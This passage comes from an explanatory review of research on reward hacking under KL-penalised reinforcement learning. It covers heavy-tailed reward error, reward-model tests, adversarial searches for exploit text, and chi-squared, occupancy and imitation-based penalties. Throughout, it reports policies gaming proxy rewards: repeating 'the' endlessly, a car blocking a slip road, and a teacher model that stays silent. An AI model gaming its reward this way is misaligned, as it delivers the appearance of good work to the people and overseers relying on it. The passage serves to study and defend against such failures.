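t × ( Var(V) + Cov(V, X) ) / ( Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X) )

They assume that V has the larger variance, which makes the numerator positive, so true reward grows without limit. Without that assumption, the numerator can be negative. The numerator is the covariance of proxy and true reward under the reference policy, so true reward rises if the two start out positively correlated and falls if the correlation is negative. Joint normality therefore rules out the reversal in the previous example, where optimisation did harm even though the proxy was positively correlated with true reward at first.

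In the second case, true reward is exponential with mean 1, and large errors occur mainly where true reward is close to zero. Selecting for a high proxy reward then drives average true reward towards zero, its lowest possible value, and a lighter error tail makes it fall faster. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², selecting for a proxy reward above 100 leaves an average true reward of about 0.0001, compared with about 0.00000001 if that probability is 1/x⁴. The heaviness of the tail alone therefore doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

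El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had separately found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues define it, is the weak form.

### Are the scores of real reward models heavy-tailed?

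Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Measuring reward error directly would require knowing the true reward, so they examined the proxy reward instead. If the proxy reward is light-tailed, the error is probably light-tailed too, because a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled out by a heavy tail in the true reward.

| Reward model | Text scored | Distribution of scores |
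|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Approximately normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | Heavier-tailed than normal; unclear whether heavy-tailed |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, written by Llama 2 7B-chat | Approximately normal, with a longer tail of low scores |

Three diagnostics tested how heavy the tail was. The first plots the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution, so normal scores form a straight line. The second does the same with an exponential distribution, and the curve bends upwards if the scores have a heavier tail than the exponential and downwards if they have a lighter one. The third, the Hill estimator, measures how far the highest scores exceed a cutoff, on a logarithmic scale. For a power law, it settles at a steady value as the cutoff changes.

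For Starling's scores on Llama's text, the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimator didn't settle, so both pointed to a light tail. On random tokens, one outlier left the exponential plot ambiguous. Llama's text is the more relevant test because real training starts from a language model rather than random tokens.

Sampling can't reveal much about extreme scores. Among 30,000 draws from the power law x⁻³, the largest is typically around 30, while the exploits with the lowest KL divergence in the earlier table have scores above a million. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring text with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method developed for attacking language models. It repeatedly changes tokens, using the reward model's gradients to choose changes that are likely to raise the score.

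The best text scored 2.2377 with Starling, but its log probability under Llama was −1,339.70. Suppose a policy gives this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its divergence is about

0.01 × ( ln 0.01 + 1,339.70 ) = 13.35 nats

The paper gives the average reward under Llama as 0.3329, which implies a gain of 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019. It reports the gain as 0.02571, which matches an average of −0.3329, so the printed average is probably missing a minus sign. Either gain is tiny, whereas a quantilizer could gain about 4.8 standard deviations at the same divergence if the scores were normally distributed.

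Text this improbable would need a score of about 67,000 to raise average reward by 1 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. The search found no score anywhere near that, which is good evidence against this kind of low-divergence exploit in Starling. But it covered only a minute part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, and a stronger search might find much higher scores.

Later evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues also observe that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But in one of their experiments, heavy-tailed scores arose from attacks on a reward model's weaknesses, not from a tail the researchers had added. A reward model can thus look light-tailed on ordinary text but produce a much heavier tail when an optimiser exploits its flaws.

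### Training with artificially heavy tails

Ordinary reward models looked light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues added a heavy-tailed error to one. They treated the original model, derived from Pythia 1B, as the true reward, and made the error depend on how often a reply contained the word "the". They then trained Pythia 1B on the combined reward using PPO, with a controller that adjusted the KL penalty to steer the KL divergence towards a target of 0.5 nats.

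Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later its replies repeated the word a very large number of times, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The penalty didn't prevent exploitation. But the result differs from the theorem, because the policies in the proof behave like the reference policy almost all the time, whereas this one visibly deteriorated. If such replies were common, the controller had probably also failed to keep the divergence near its target.

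Zhang and colleagues changed the tail of the reward scores without changing how the replies ranked. They raised the absolute value of each score to a power κ of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. At κ = 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on these scores using GRPO and measured true reward with a separate, stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, true reward rose and then collapsed, while proxy reward generally kept rising.

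The collapse shows that a sensible ranking of replies isn't enough, because the size of extreme scores also affects training. Part of the effect may come from scale. If scores start out normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the transformation at κ = 8 raises the standard deviation to about 1,400. The researchers kept β at 1, so unless their training code rescaled the scores again, the penalty was also much weaker relative to the reward. They found similar instability when they added heavy-tailed noise instead, and true reward was more stable when they replaced the KL penalty with one that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily.

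### Would training find these policies?

As Kwa and colleagues point out, the first theorem shows that certain policies exist, but not that training reaches them. A penalised objective with no maximum can keep rising in many ways. The researchers think proxy reward and divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case true reward might grow too.

Training would rarely reach the most extreme policies by chance alone. In the power-law example, the reference policy exceeds 10,000 in one of every trillion replies, so a training run that samples 100 million replies has about one chance in 10,000 of sampling one. Training can reach them more easily if small steps towards the exploit also raise the reward. In the experiment with "the", each extra use of the word raised the score, so the model could learn the exploit gradually.

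*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* originally claimed that the exploitation might be impossible to detect from the policy's actions alone. A reader pointed out that rewards large enough to change the policy would show up as outliers during training. Kwa agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult". In the example with t = 10,000, one reply in 1,000 scores above 10,000, so anyone logging the highest rewards would soon notice the problem. He remained concerned about future training methods that are harder to inspect, or that produce systems able to pursue high rewards they never encountered in training.

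A fixed KL budget limits how far a policy can diverge from the reference, and Kwa and colleagues expect this limit to make catastrophic Goodhart more likely. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary replies, the frequency of its reward exploits, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits use more of the budget, so the policy must give up some quality or exploit less often. Suppose exploits contribute a million to average proxy reward and quality contributes 3. Giving up all the quality would lower that average by 3, while halving the frequency of exploits would lower it by 500,000, so the policy sacrifices quality first. This argument about incentives is plausible, but they don't prove that it holds for real training.

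### Bounded and clipped rewards

A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can give only finitely many replies, so its reward has a finite maximum and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues reply that a reward can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters.

If all rewards lie within a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with KL divergence K from the reference policy can't raise average reward by more than R√(K/2). At 0.02 nats, this limit is 0.2 for rewards between −1 and 1, but 100,000 for a range of a million. A bound on reward therefore gives useful protection only if it is small compared with the gains that designers want from ordinary improvement.

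Some work on bounded rewards uses the word "tail" differently. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) scales proxy rewards to between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many replies score near the maximum. Catastrophic Goodhart can't occur in this bounded setting, but the shape of the distribution still affects how strongly designers should select for high proxy reward.

Designers can impose a small bound by clipping scores to a chosen interval. Clipping would have prevented the collapse into repetitions of "the", and some PPO implementations already include it. Researchers have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1 in experiments on Atari games.

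Clipping must apply to each reply's score. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average proxy reward instead, then subtracts the KL penalty. A policy that only rarely produces exploits can bring this function close to its maximum with almost no divergence from the reference. Changing the policy further then increases the penalty but can barely increase the function, so every near-optimal policy has about the same true reward as the reference.

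Clipping can introduce reward error when extreme outcomes matter. Suppose a trading system can make a bet that wins 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 1,000 units otherwise. The bet loses 9.01 units on average, but if the designers clip rewards to between −1 and 1, it appears to gain 0.98. Clipping is thus safest when high scores come mostly from error, and risky when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed.

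Clipping also doesn't correct errors inside the interval. In the earlier example of an ordinary reply, a good reply and an exploit, the exploit scored only 4, but the policy still gave it most of the probability once β was small.

### Overoptimization with light tails

Gao and colleagues found that true reward fell under strong optimisation. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear light-tailed, and if error were both light-tailed and independent of true reward, true reward should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent. Replies with large errors may have features that people dislike, in which case favouring those replies also lowers true reward.

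They allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. Gao and colleagues' results can't establish which explanation is correct, but the counterexamples above show that dependence alone can produce a decline.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF works as well as it does. They suggest designing reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, so that high-error replies would be no worse than others. This would be hard to verify, because developers would have to measure true reward on the high-scoring replies that the reference policy almost never gives.

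## Other measures of distance: chi-squared divergence and visited states

A KL limit lets a policy multiply the probability of a rare action enormously, while a quantilizer's cap on the probability ratio prevents this. Chi-squared divergence lies between them. It is the variance of the probability ratio under the reference policy, which also equals the average ratio under the new policy, minus 1:

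χ²(π‖π0) = Σ π0(a) × ( π(a)/π0(a) − 1 )² = E_π[ π(a)/π0(a) ] − 1

KL divergence instead averages the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. If the new policy makes an action a million times more likely, that action adds a million times its new probability to the chi-squared divergence, but only 13.8 times that probability to the KL divergence.

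### One quantilizer, several limits

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by 100. Its largest probability ratio is therefore 100, its chi-squared divergence is 100 − 1 = 99, and its KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If designers hold another policy to just one of these values, the choice of measure greatly affects how much more likely that policy can make an event that the reference policy produces once in a million times.

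Let p be the event's reference probability and x its new one. The smallest change that reaches x multiplies every action in the event by x/p and every other action by (1 − x)/(1 − p), because uneven changes only add divergence. The limits then become:

- Probability ratio: x/p ≤ 100, so x is at most 0.01%.
- Chi-squared: (x − p)² / (p(1 − p)) ≤ 99, so x is at most about √(99p), or 1%.
- KL: x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) ≤ 4.6. At x = 0.38 the two terms are 4.88 and −0.30, so x is at most about 38%.

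Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same event, is a weaker constraint still. The quantilizer raises the total probability of the actions it keeps from 1% to 100%, so its total variation distance from the reference policy is 0.99. A policy held only to that limit can raise the probability of any event by up to 99 percentage points, even one that never happens under the reference policy. By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance, but the converse is false.

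The last column of the table shows the most that true reward can rise under each limit, in standard deviations, if the proxy is perfect and rewards are normally distributed.

| Limit | Value | One-in-a-million event | One-in-100-million event | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 2.67 |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 1% | 0.1% | 2.75 |
| KL | 4.6 nats | 38% | 28% | 3.03 |
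| Total variation | 0.99 | 99% | 99% | Unlimited |

If the event is made a hundred times rarer, the highest probability the policy can give it falls by a factor of 100 under the ratio cap and 10 under the chi-squared limit, but by only about a quarter under the KL limit. In this example, replacing the KL limit with the chi-squared limit gives up about 9% of the possible gain.

### Which errors chi-squared contains

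Write w for the probability ratio and σ_X for the standard deviation of the reward error X under the reference policy. Since w averages 1 under that policy, the rise in average error is

E_π[X] − E_0[X] = Σ π0(a) × (w(a) − 1) × (X(a) − E_0[X])

The right-hand side is the covariance of w and X under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of w is √χ², so

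E_π[X] − E_0[X] ≤ σ_X × √χ²

The proof requires only a finite variance, which many heavy-tailed errors have. In the earlier power-law example, some policies gained 15 units of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. The standard deviation there was 0.87, so any policy with that gain must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The policies in the example have far more, and their chi-squared divergence grows as their KL divergence shrinks.

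If the variance is infinite, so is the bound, and the failure returns. Suppose the probability of an error above t is t^(−1.5), which gives a finite mean but an infinite variance. A policy that raises the total probability of errors above t to 10/t gains about 30 units of error, with a chi-squared divergence of about 100/√t, which is only 0.001 at t = 10 billion.

Each constraint works under a different condition on the error. A limit on total variation requires bounded error, a limit on KL requires a light tail, a limit on chi-squared requires finite variance, and a cap on the ratio requires only a finite mean.

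### Linear instead of exponential tilting

A chi-squared penalty also changes the shape of the best policy, because it tilts the reference probabilities linearly instead of exponentially:

π(a) = π0(a) × ( 1 + s × (U(a) − E_0[U]) )

Here s grows as the penalty weakens. The formula holds until the lowest-scoring action's multiplier reaches zero, after which the policy drops that action. Up to that point, true reward changes by exactly s times the covariance of proxy and true reward under the reference policy, so it keeps rising if the two are positively correlated under that policy. Under a KL penalty, the relevant covariance is the one under the current policy, which can turn negative long before any action disappears.

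In the earlier example of an ordinary reply, a good reply and an exploit, the average proxy reward is 0.33, so the probability of the ordinary reply reaches zero at s = 3.03. The table compares the policy at that point with a KL-penalised policy that has the same KL divergence of 1.28 nats.

| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.28 |
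| KL penalty | 26% | 34% | 40% | −0.06 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0% | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |

Weakening the chi-squared penalty further lowers true reward, because only the good reply and the exploit remain and the exploit scores higher.

### A lower bound on true reward

Reward error is hard to measure directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues work with the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Let U′ and V′ be the proxy and true rewards after subtracting their reference averages and dividing by their reference standard deviations. Split the proxy into a part that follows true reward and a part W that is uncorrelated with it:

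U′ = rV′ + √(1 − r²) × W

Under the reference policy, W has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Optimisation can raise its average by at most √χ², by the inequality above. Averaging under the new policy and rearranging gives

E_π[V′] ≥ (1/r) × ( E_π[U′] − √(1 − r²) × √χ² )

Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 4. If the proxy has risen by 2 standard deviations, true reward has risen by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If the proxy has risen by only 1, the bound is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen.

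The most that the bound can guarantee is smaller for a worse proxy, despite the factor 1/r. Proxy reward can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations, so the bound is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is 0.5√χ² at r = 0.8 and 0.1√χ² at r = 0.2.

Designers can maximise the bound by training on

E_π[U] − λ√χ², where λ = σ_U × √(1 − r²)

The bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that actually maximises the bound has at least as much true reward as the reference policy. However, it may not have more. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a decision problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a bound above zero.

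The paper also gives a condition under which a learned reward model qualifies: if its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the variance of true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε.

### Why compare visited states

When a policy acts over many steps, its expected reward depends on its occupancy measure, so the proof requires the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. RLHF compares action probabilities instead, and small changes in those can add up to a large difference in which states the policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a blood-glucose simulator, in which a policy usually gives only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

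The paper proves that no penalty on the average divergence between action choices can guarantee an improvement in general. In its counterexample with r = 0.5, the proxy is right in three-quarters of runs. Nearly all the other runs start in a good state with a one-way exit to a bad one, and the proxy ranks the bad state above the good one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy takes the exit on 1% of steps, while a new policy takes it on 2%.

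The average KL divergence between action choices is only 0.0003 nats per step, but the share of discounted time in the good state falls from a half to a third. Proxy reward rises by 0.083 standard deviations and true reward falls by the same amount. A KL penalty on actions would need a β of about 250 to outweigh the gain in proxy reward. The penalty on occupancy measures is 0.14 for the same change, which exceeds that gain.

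The failure depends partly on averaging the action divergence over steps. Summed over the whole run with the usual discounting, the action divergence is 0.033 nats, while the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.014 nats. The summed action divergence is always at least as large as the occupancy divergence, so a strong enough action penalty limits how much state visits can change, if the designer knows how long runs last. It also penalises harmless changes in action that lead to the same states.

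For a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. The policy doesn't choose the prompt, so the probability ratio of a prompt and reply together equals the ratio of the reply alone. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Chi-squared divergence must be computed over the whole reply, because the divergences of individual tokens don't add up to the total. A hundred independent tokens with a divergence of 0.1 each have a combined divergence of 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 13,800.

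### Results in four settings

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties by training on deliberately flawed proxies:

- Traffic: the proxy is average speed instead of commute time. Without a penalty, a car learned to stop on the motorway slip road and block everyone behind it, so that traffic on the main road kept moving fast.
- Pandemic: the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdown decisions.
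- Glucose: the proxy stresses the price of insulin and the true reward measures the patient's health risk.
- RLHF: a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward.

The reference policies in the three simulators imitated a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, and a standard insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

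| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared, states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – |
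| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Penalising differences in visited states rather than actions mattered more than the choice of divergence. In the glucose task, both penalties on visited states closed more than 80% of the gap in true reward between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while both penalties on actions left true reward slightly below the reference level. Switching from KL to chi-squared brought little further improvement in this task.

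A version that compared only states did best of all in the pandemic task, at −10.24 with KL and −10.68 with chi-squared, but did worse than the action penalties in traffic, at −1.34 and −2.18. Only the version that compared states and actions together beat the matching action penalty in all three simulators.

In RLHF, the main advantage of chi-squared was reliability. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's replies to the reference policy's 52.8% of the time with chi-squared and 51.5% with KL, a small difference. But the five chi-squared runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while one KL run fell to 11.9%. Chi-squared also improved median true reward at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, compared with two for KL. A stronger KL penalty also gave steady results, but only about a quarter of chi-squared's gain.

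Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer couldn't do. The table therefore shows how well each penalty works at a well-chosen strength.

### Limited data and chi-squared preference optimisation

A reward model can also be wrong because it has seen too few comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study training on a fixed set of n comparisons between replies from the reference policy. They measure how poorly those data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient:

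C(π) = E_π[ π(a)/π0(a) ] = 1 + χ²(π‖π0)

The coefficient C(π) is 1 for the reference policy and 100 for the 0.01-quantilizer. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does in simple cases. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error under π is then at most of order √(C(π)/n), so a policy with a coefficient of 100 needs about 100 times as much data as the reference policy to guarantee the same accuracy.

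A KL limit gives much weaker protection. A set of 10,000 replies has a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000, so the reward model's score for that fault may be only a guess. A policy within 1 nat of the reference can produce the fault in up to 16% of its replies. With a million replies, a fault that occurs once in a million is just as likely to be missing, and the policy can produce it in up to 9.5% of its replies. A quantilizer at 1 nat has a chi-squared divergence of 1.72, and limiting chi-squared to that value lowers the two maximum rates to 1.3% and 0.13%.

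Huang and colleagues report that, in a simplified setting, the known guarantees for PPO and DPO depend on the worst coverage of any policy the model could represent. Even an algorithm that maximises the estimated reward without a penalty can achieve that kind of guarantee. They want a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the policy the developer hopes to match.

Pessimism provides it. Let b(π) be a penalty at least as large as the reward model's average error on π, let π̂ be the policy that maximises E[U] − b, and let π* be any other policy. Then

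E_π̂[V] ≥ E_π̂[U] − b(π̂) ≥ E_π*[U] − b(π*) ≥ E_π*[V] − 2b(π*)

The first and last steps hold because b bounds the error, and the middle step holds because π̂ is the maximiser. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. Taking π* to be the reference policy shows that the trained policy can't be much worse than the reference.

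Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. It combines the chi-squared and KL penalties, so the reward implied by a policy is, up to a constant,

β × ( π(a)/π0(a) + ln( π(a)/π0(a) ) )

DPO's formula uses only the logarithm of the probability ratio. In the earlier example, with a 90% preference and β = 0.1, DPO had to change the odds between the replies by a factor of 3.5 billion. If the rejected reply keeps its reference probability, χPO fits the same preference by making the preferred reply about 20 times as likely as under the reference policy. χPO doesn't similarly limit how far the rejected reply's probability can fall, because the logarithm alone can supply the required difference.

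Several groups had proposed a simpler remedy, which adds an imitation term to DPO. Huang and colleagues also prove that this remedy lacks the same guarantee unless the set of possible policies satisfies a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

The guarantee for χPO covers errors from limited data. It assumes that people's choices follow a single underlying score and that this score is the true reward, so χPO can't correct for labellers' consistent preference for flattering answers. Huang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of this kind is impossible for preferences that don't follow any single score. A repeated version of χPO, in which the model competes against itself, has a weaker guarantee for such preferences.

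### The worst reward with a given correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound is valid, but true reward often can't fall that far. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards whose correlation with the proxy is r.

The result follows from splitting true reward instead of the proxy. Write V′ = rU′ + √(1 − r²) × W, where W is now uncorrelated with the proxy. Part of the variation in the probability ratio follows the proxy, and an adversary who chooses W can't use that part. It accounts for (E_π[U′])² of the chi-squared divergence, so the worst case is

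r × E_π[U′] − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − (E_π[U′])² )

The table compares the two formulas for r = 0.8 and χ² = 4, in standard deviations.

| Rise in proxy reward | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

Both formulas equal zero when the proxy has risen by √(1 − r²) × √χ², so they certify the same policies as no worse than the reference. The exact version differs in how much improvement it guarantees and in which of those policies it ranks highest.

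Liu and colleagues trained policies on the exact worst case in the same four settings and a small gridworld. These policies had better worst-case reward than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the actual true reward. The worst-case comparison somewhat favours the new method, which trains on that quantity. Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Across these samples, the new policies generally had a higher average reward and less variation.

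A second version assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features a policy could be exploiting. It did best when the worst case used the features assumed in training, but did less well when true reward depended on other features.

### Costs

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to predict whether a state and action came from the new policy or the reference policy. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's visits for that state and action. The algorithm uses this output to reduce the reward.

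Liu and colleagues found that the discriminator in the original code had barely learned. In the traffic task, its loss stayed near 1.4, which is about what guessing would give. Training it for longer cut the loss below 0.2 and greatly reduced visits to states that the reference policy never reaches, where the theory allows unlimited harm. Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments are therefore weaker evidence for the theory than they first appear, although the penalty evidently helped.

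Estimating chi-squared from samples is also difficult because a few very large ratios can dominate it. If a policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 actions, a batch of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of missing it. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues discarded the top and bottom 1% of ratios when estimating the divergence, which would remove such an exploit from the estimate every time. They also clipped the penalty on each state and action, and training crashed without any clipping. In the pandemic task, the limit was only about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so a high enough proxy reward could outweigh the penalty.

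The designer must also choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the highest worst-case reward. They chose r = 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. This method doesn't require the true reward, but it doesn't measure the actual correlation either. Setting r too low is safe and only makes training more cautious, but the guarantee no longer holds if r is too high.

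A sample of ordinary behaviour can easily overestimate r. Suppose the correlation appears to be 0.9, but one action in a million has a proxy reward 1,000 standard deviations too high. These rare actions double the variance of the proxy, so the real correlation is about 0.64 and the penalty should be 2.5 times as strong. A sample of 10,000 actions would miss them 99% of the time.

Limiting actions that are rare under the reference policy also limits the good ones among them. If the reference policy uses an excellent strategy once in a million attempts, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 can use it at most 1% of the time. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty closed only 21% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward.

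## When the reference policy is itself unsafe or inaccurate

Limiting how far a policy can move from a reference policy protects people only if the reference policy itself behaves well. For language models, the reference is usually a network trained to imitate human writing, and it can behave differently from the people it imitates. It may already exploit the proxy reward, or perform so badly that no policy close to it can get good results.

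### Close to the imitator, far from the people

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a reference policy π0 that imitates a trusted policy τ, such as the behaviour of careful human operators. Designers want the new policy π to stay close to τ, but they can only limit its distance from π0. Training π0 to imitate τ makes KL(τ‖π0) small, and penalising π for moving away from π0 makes KL(π‖π0) small.

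With ordinary distances, two points that are both near a third point must be near each other. This rule is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence doesn't obey it. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin. Suppose the trusted policy never produces heads, while the imitator and the new policy both produce heads 1% of the time. Then

- KL(π‖π0) = 0
- KL(τ‖π0) = ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats
- KL(π‖τ) = ∞

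Making heads rarer brings the second divergence as close to zero as we like, but the third stays infinite.

A similar problem arises when the trusted policy's probability of a harmful action is tiny but not zero. Suppose human operators (the trusted policy, τ) would disable a safety system once in a trillion decisions, but the policy trained to imitate them (π0) does so once in 1,000. The divergence between the two, KL(τ‖π0), is only about 0.001 nats. Yet a policy within 1 nat of the imitator can disable the system up to 22% of the time, compared with about 4% for a policy within 1 nat of the operators.

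### Why more data may not fix the imitator

Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap closes extremely slowly as the imitator sees more human behaviour, even for an ideal Bayesian imitator. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the demonstrations. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length, and programs that predict the data well gain weight. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

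Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any program that predicts people well, there is a second program that copies it until E occurs and then searches for actions with a high proxy reward. Both programs make the same predictions before E, so past data can't favour one over the other. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

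The same construction works for every program, so after E the imitator assigns a total probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to seeking proxy reward. A policy that seeks proxy reward with certainty has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits (0.69Δ nats).

Their first theorem makes this precise. For any proxy reward U, any unprecedented event E and any value v below the highest expected proxy reward available at that point, there is a policy π with

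E_π[U] > v and KL(π‖π0) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K( v × π0(h) ) bits

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes or recognises something. h is the history so far, and π0(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to it. The constant d covers the code for the search. The divergence is over all of the agent's remaining actions together, and the expected reward comes from the imitator's own model of the world.

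K(U) is small if the proxy just adds up a reward signal, and K(E) is small if the event is easy to describe. The last term can also be small, even though a long history has a probability with many digits, because v can take any value below the maximum and we can choose it to make the product a power of two. This still guarantees at least half the maximum reward. For a history containing a trillion bits, describing the product takes about 40 bits plus a small overhead, and each further bit roughly halves the remaining gap to the maximum.

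If the total KL divergence from the reference policy is 300 bits, or about 208 nats, a designer who allows 0.01 nats per token will have allowed that much after about 21,000 tokens.

More data helps mainly by reducing the number of simple events that are still unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

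They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. They prove that if total variation distance is limited instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the imitation is perfect. A finite KL limit at least excludes anything the reference never does, but a Bayesian imitator gives almost every action some probability, so a KL limit to it excludes almost nothing.

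A quantilizer would do much better here if it chose once for the agent's whole lifetime. If the imitator switches to seeking reward with probability 2^(−300), a 0.01-quantilizer switches with probability at most 100 × 2^(−300), which is still negligible. The protection weakens if it quantilizes each action separately, because the factors of 100 multiply.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the original Mixtral played the student. A separate sentiment model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The conversation ended at 256 tokens, so shorter turns left room for more rewards.

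The reference policy was also the original Mixtral. The researchers found that an ordinary KL penalty was either too weak to stop a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the policy never learned. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. Even 20 nats is only 0.08 per token, less than a third of what the early OpenAI experiments on text style allowed.

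With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty exchange earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it favoured the less optimised policy.

| Less optimised policy | More optimised policy | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
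|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model | 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats | 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several silent turns, the original model also predicted silence, so further silence added almost no divergence. When the researchers lengthened the conversation without raising the total divergence budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance about the model's behaviour in a long conversation.

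With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so they infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from the human data. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't count such conversations.

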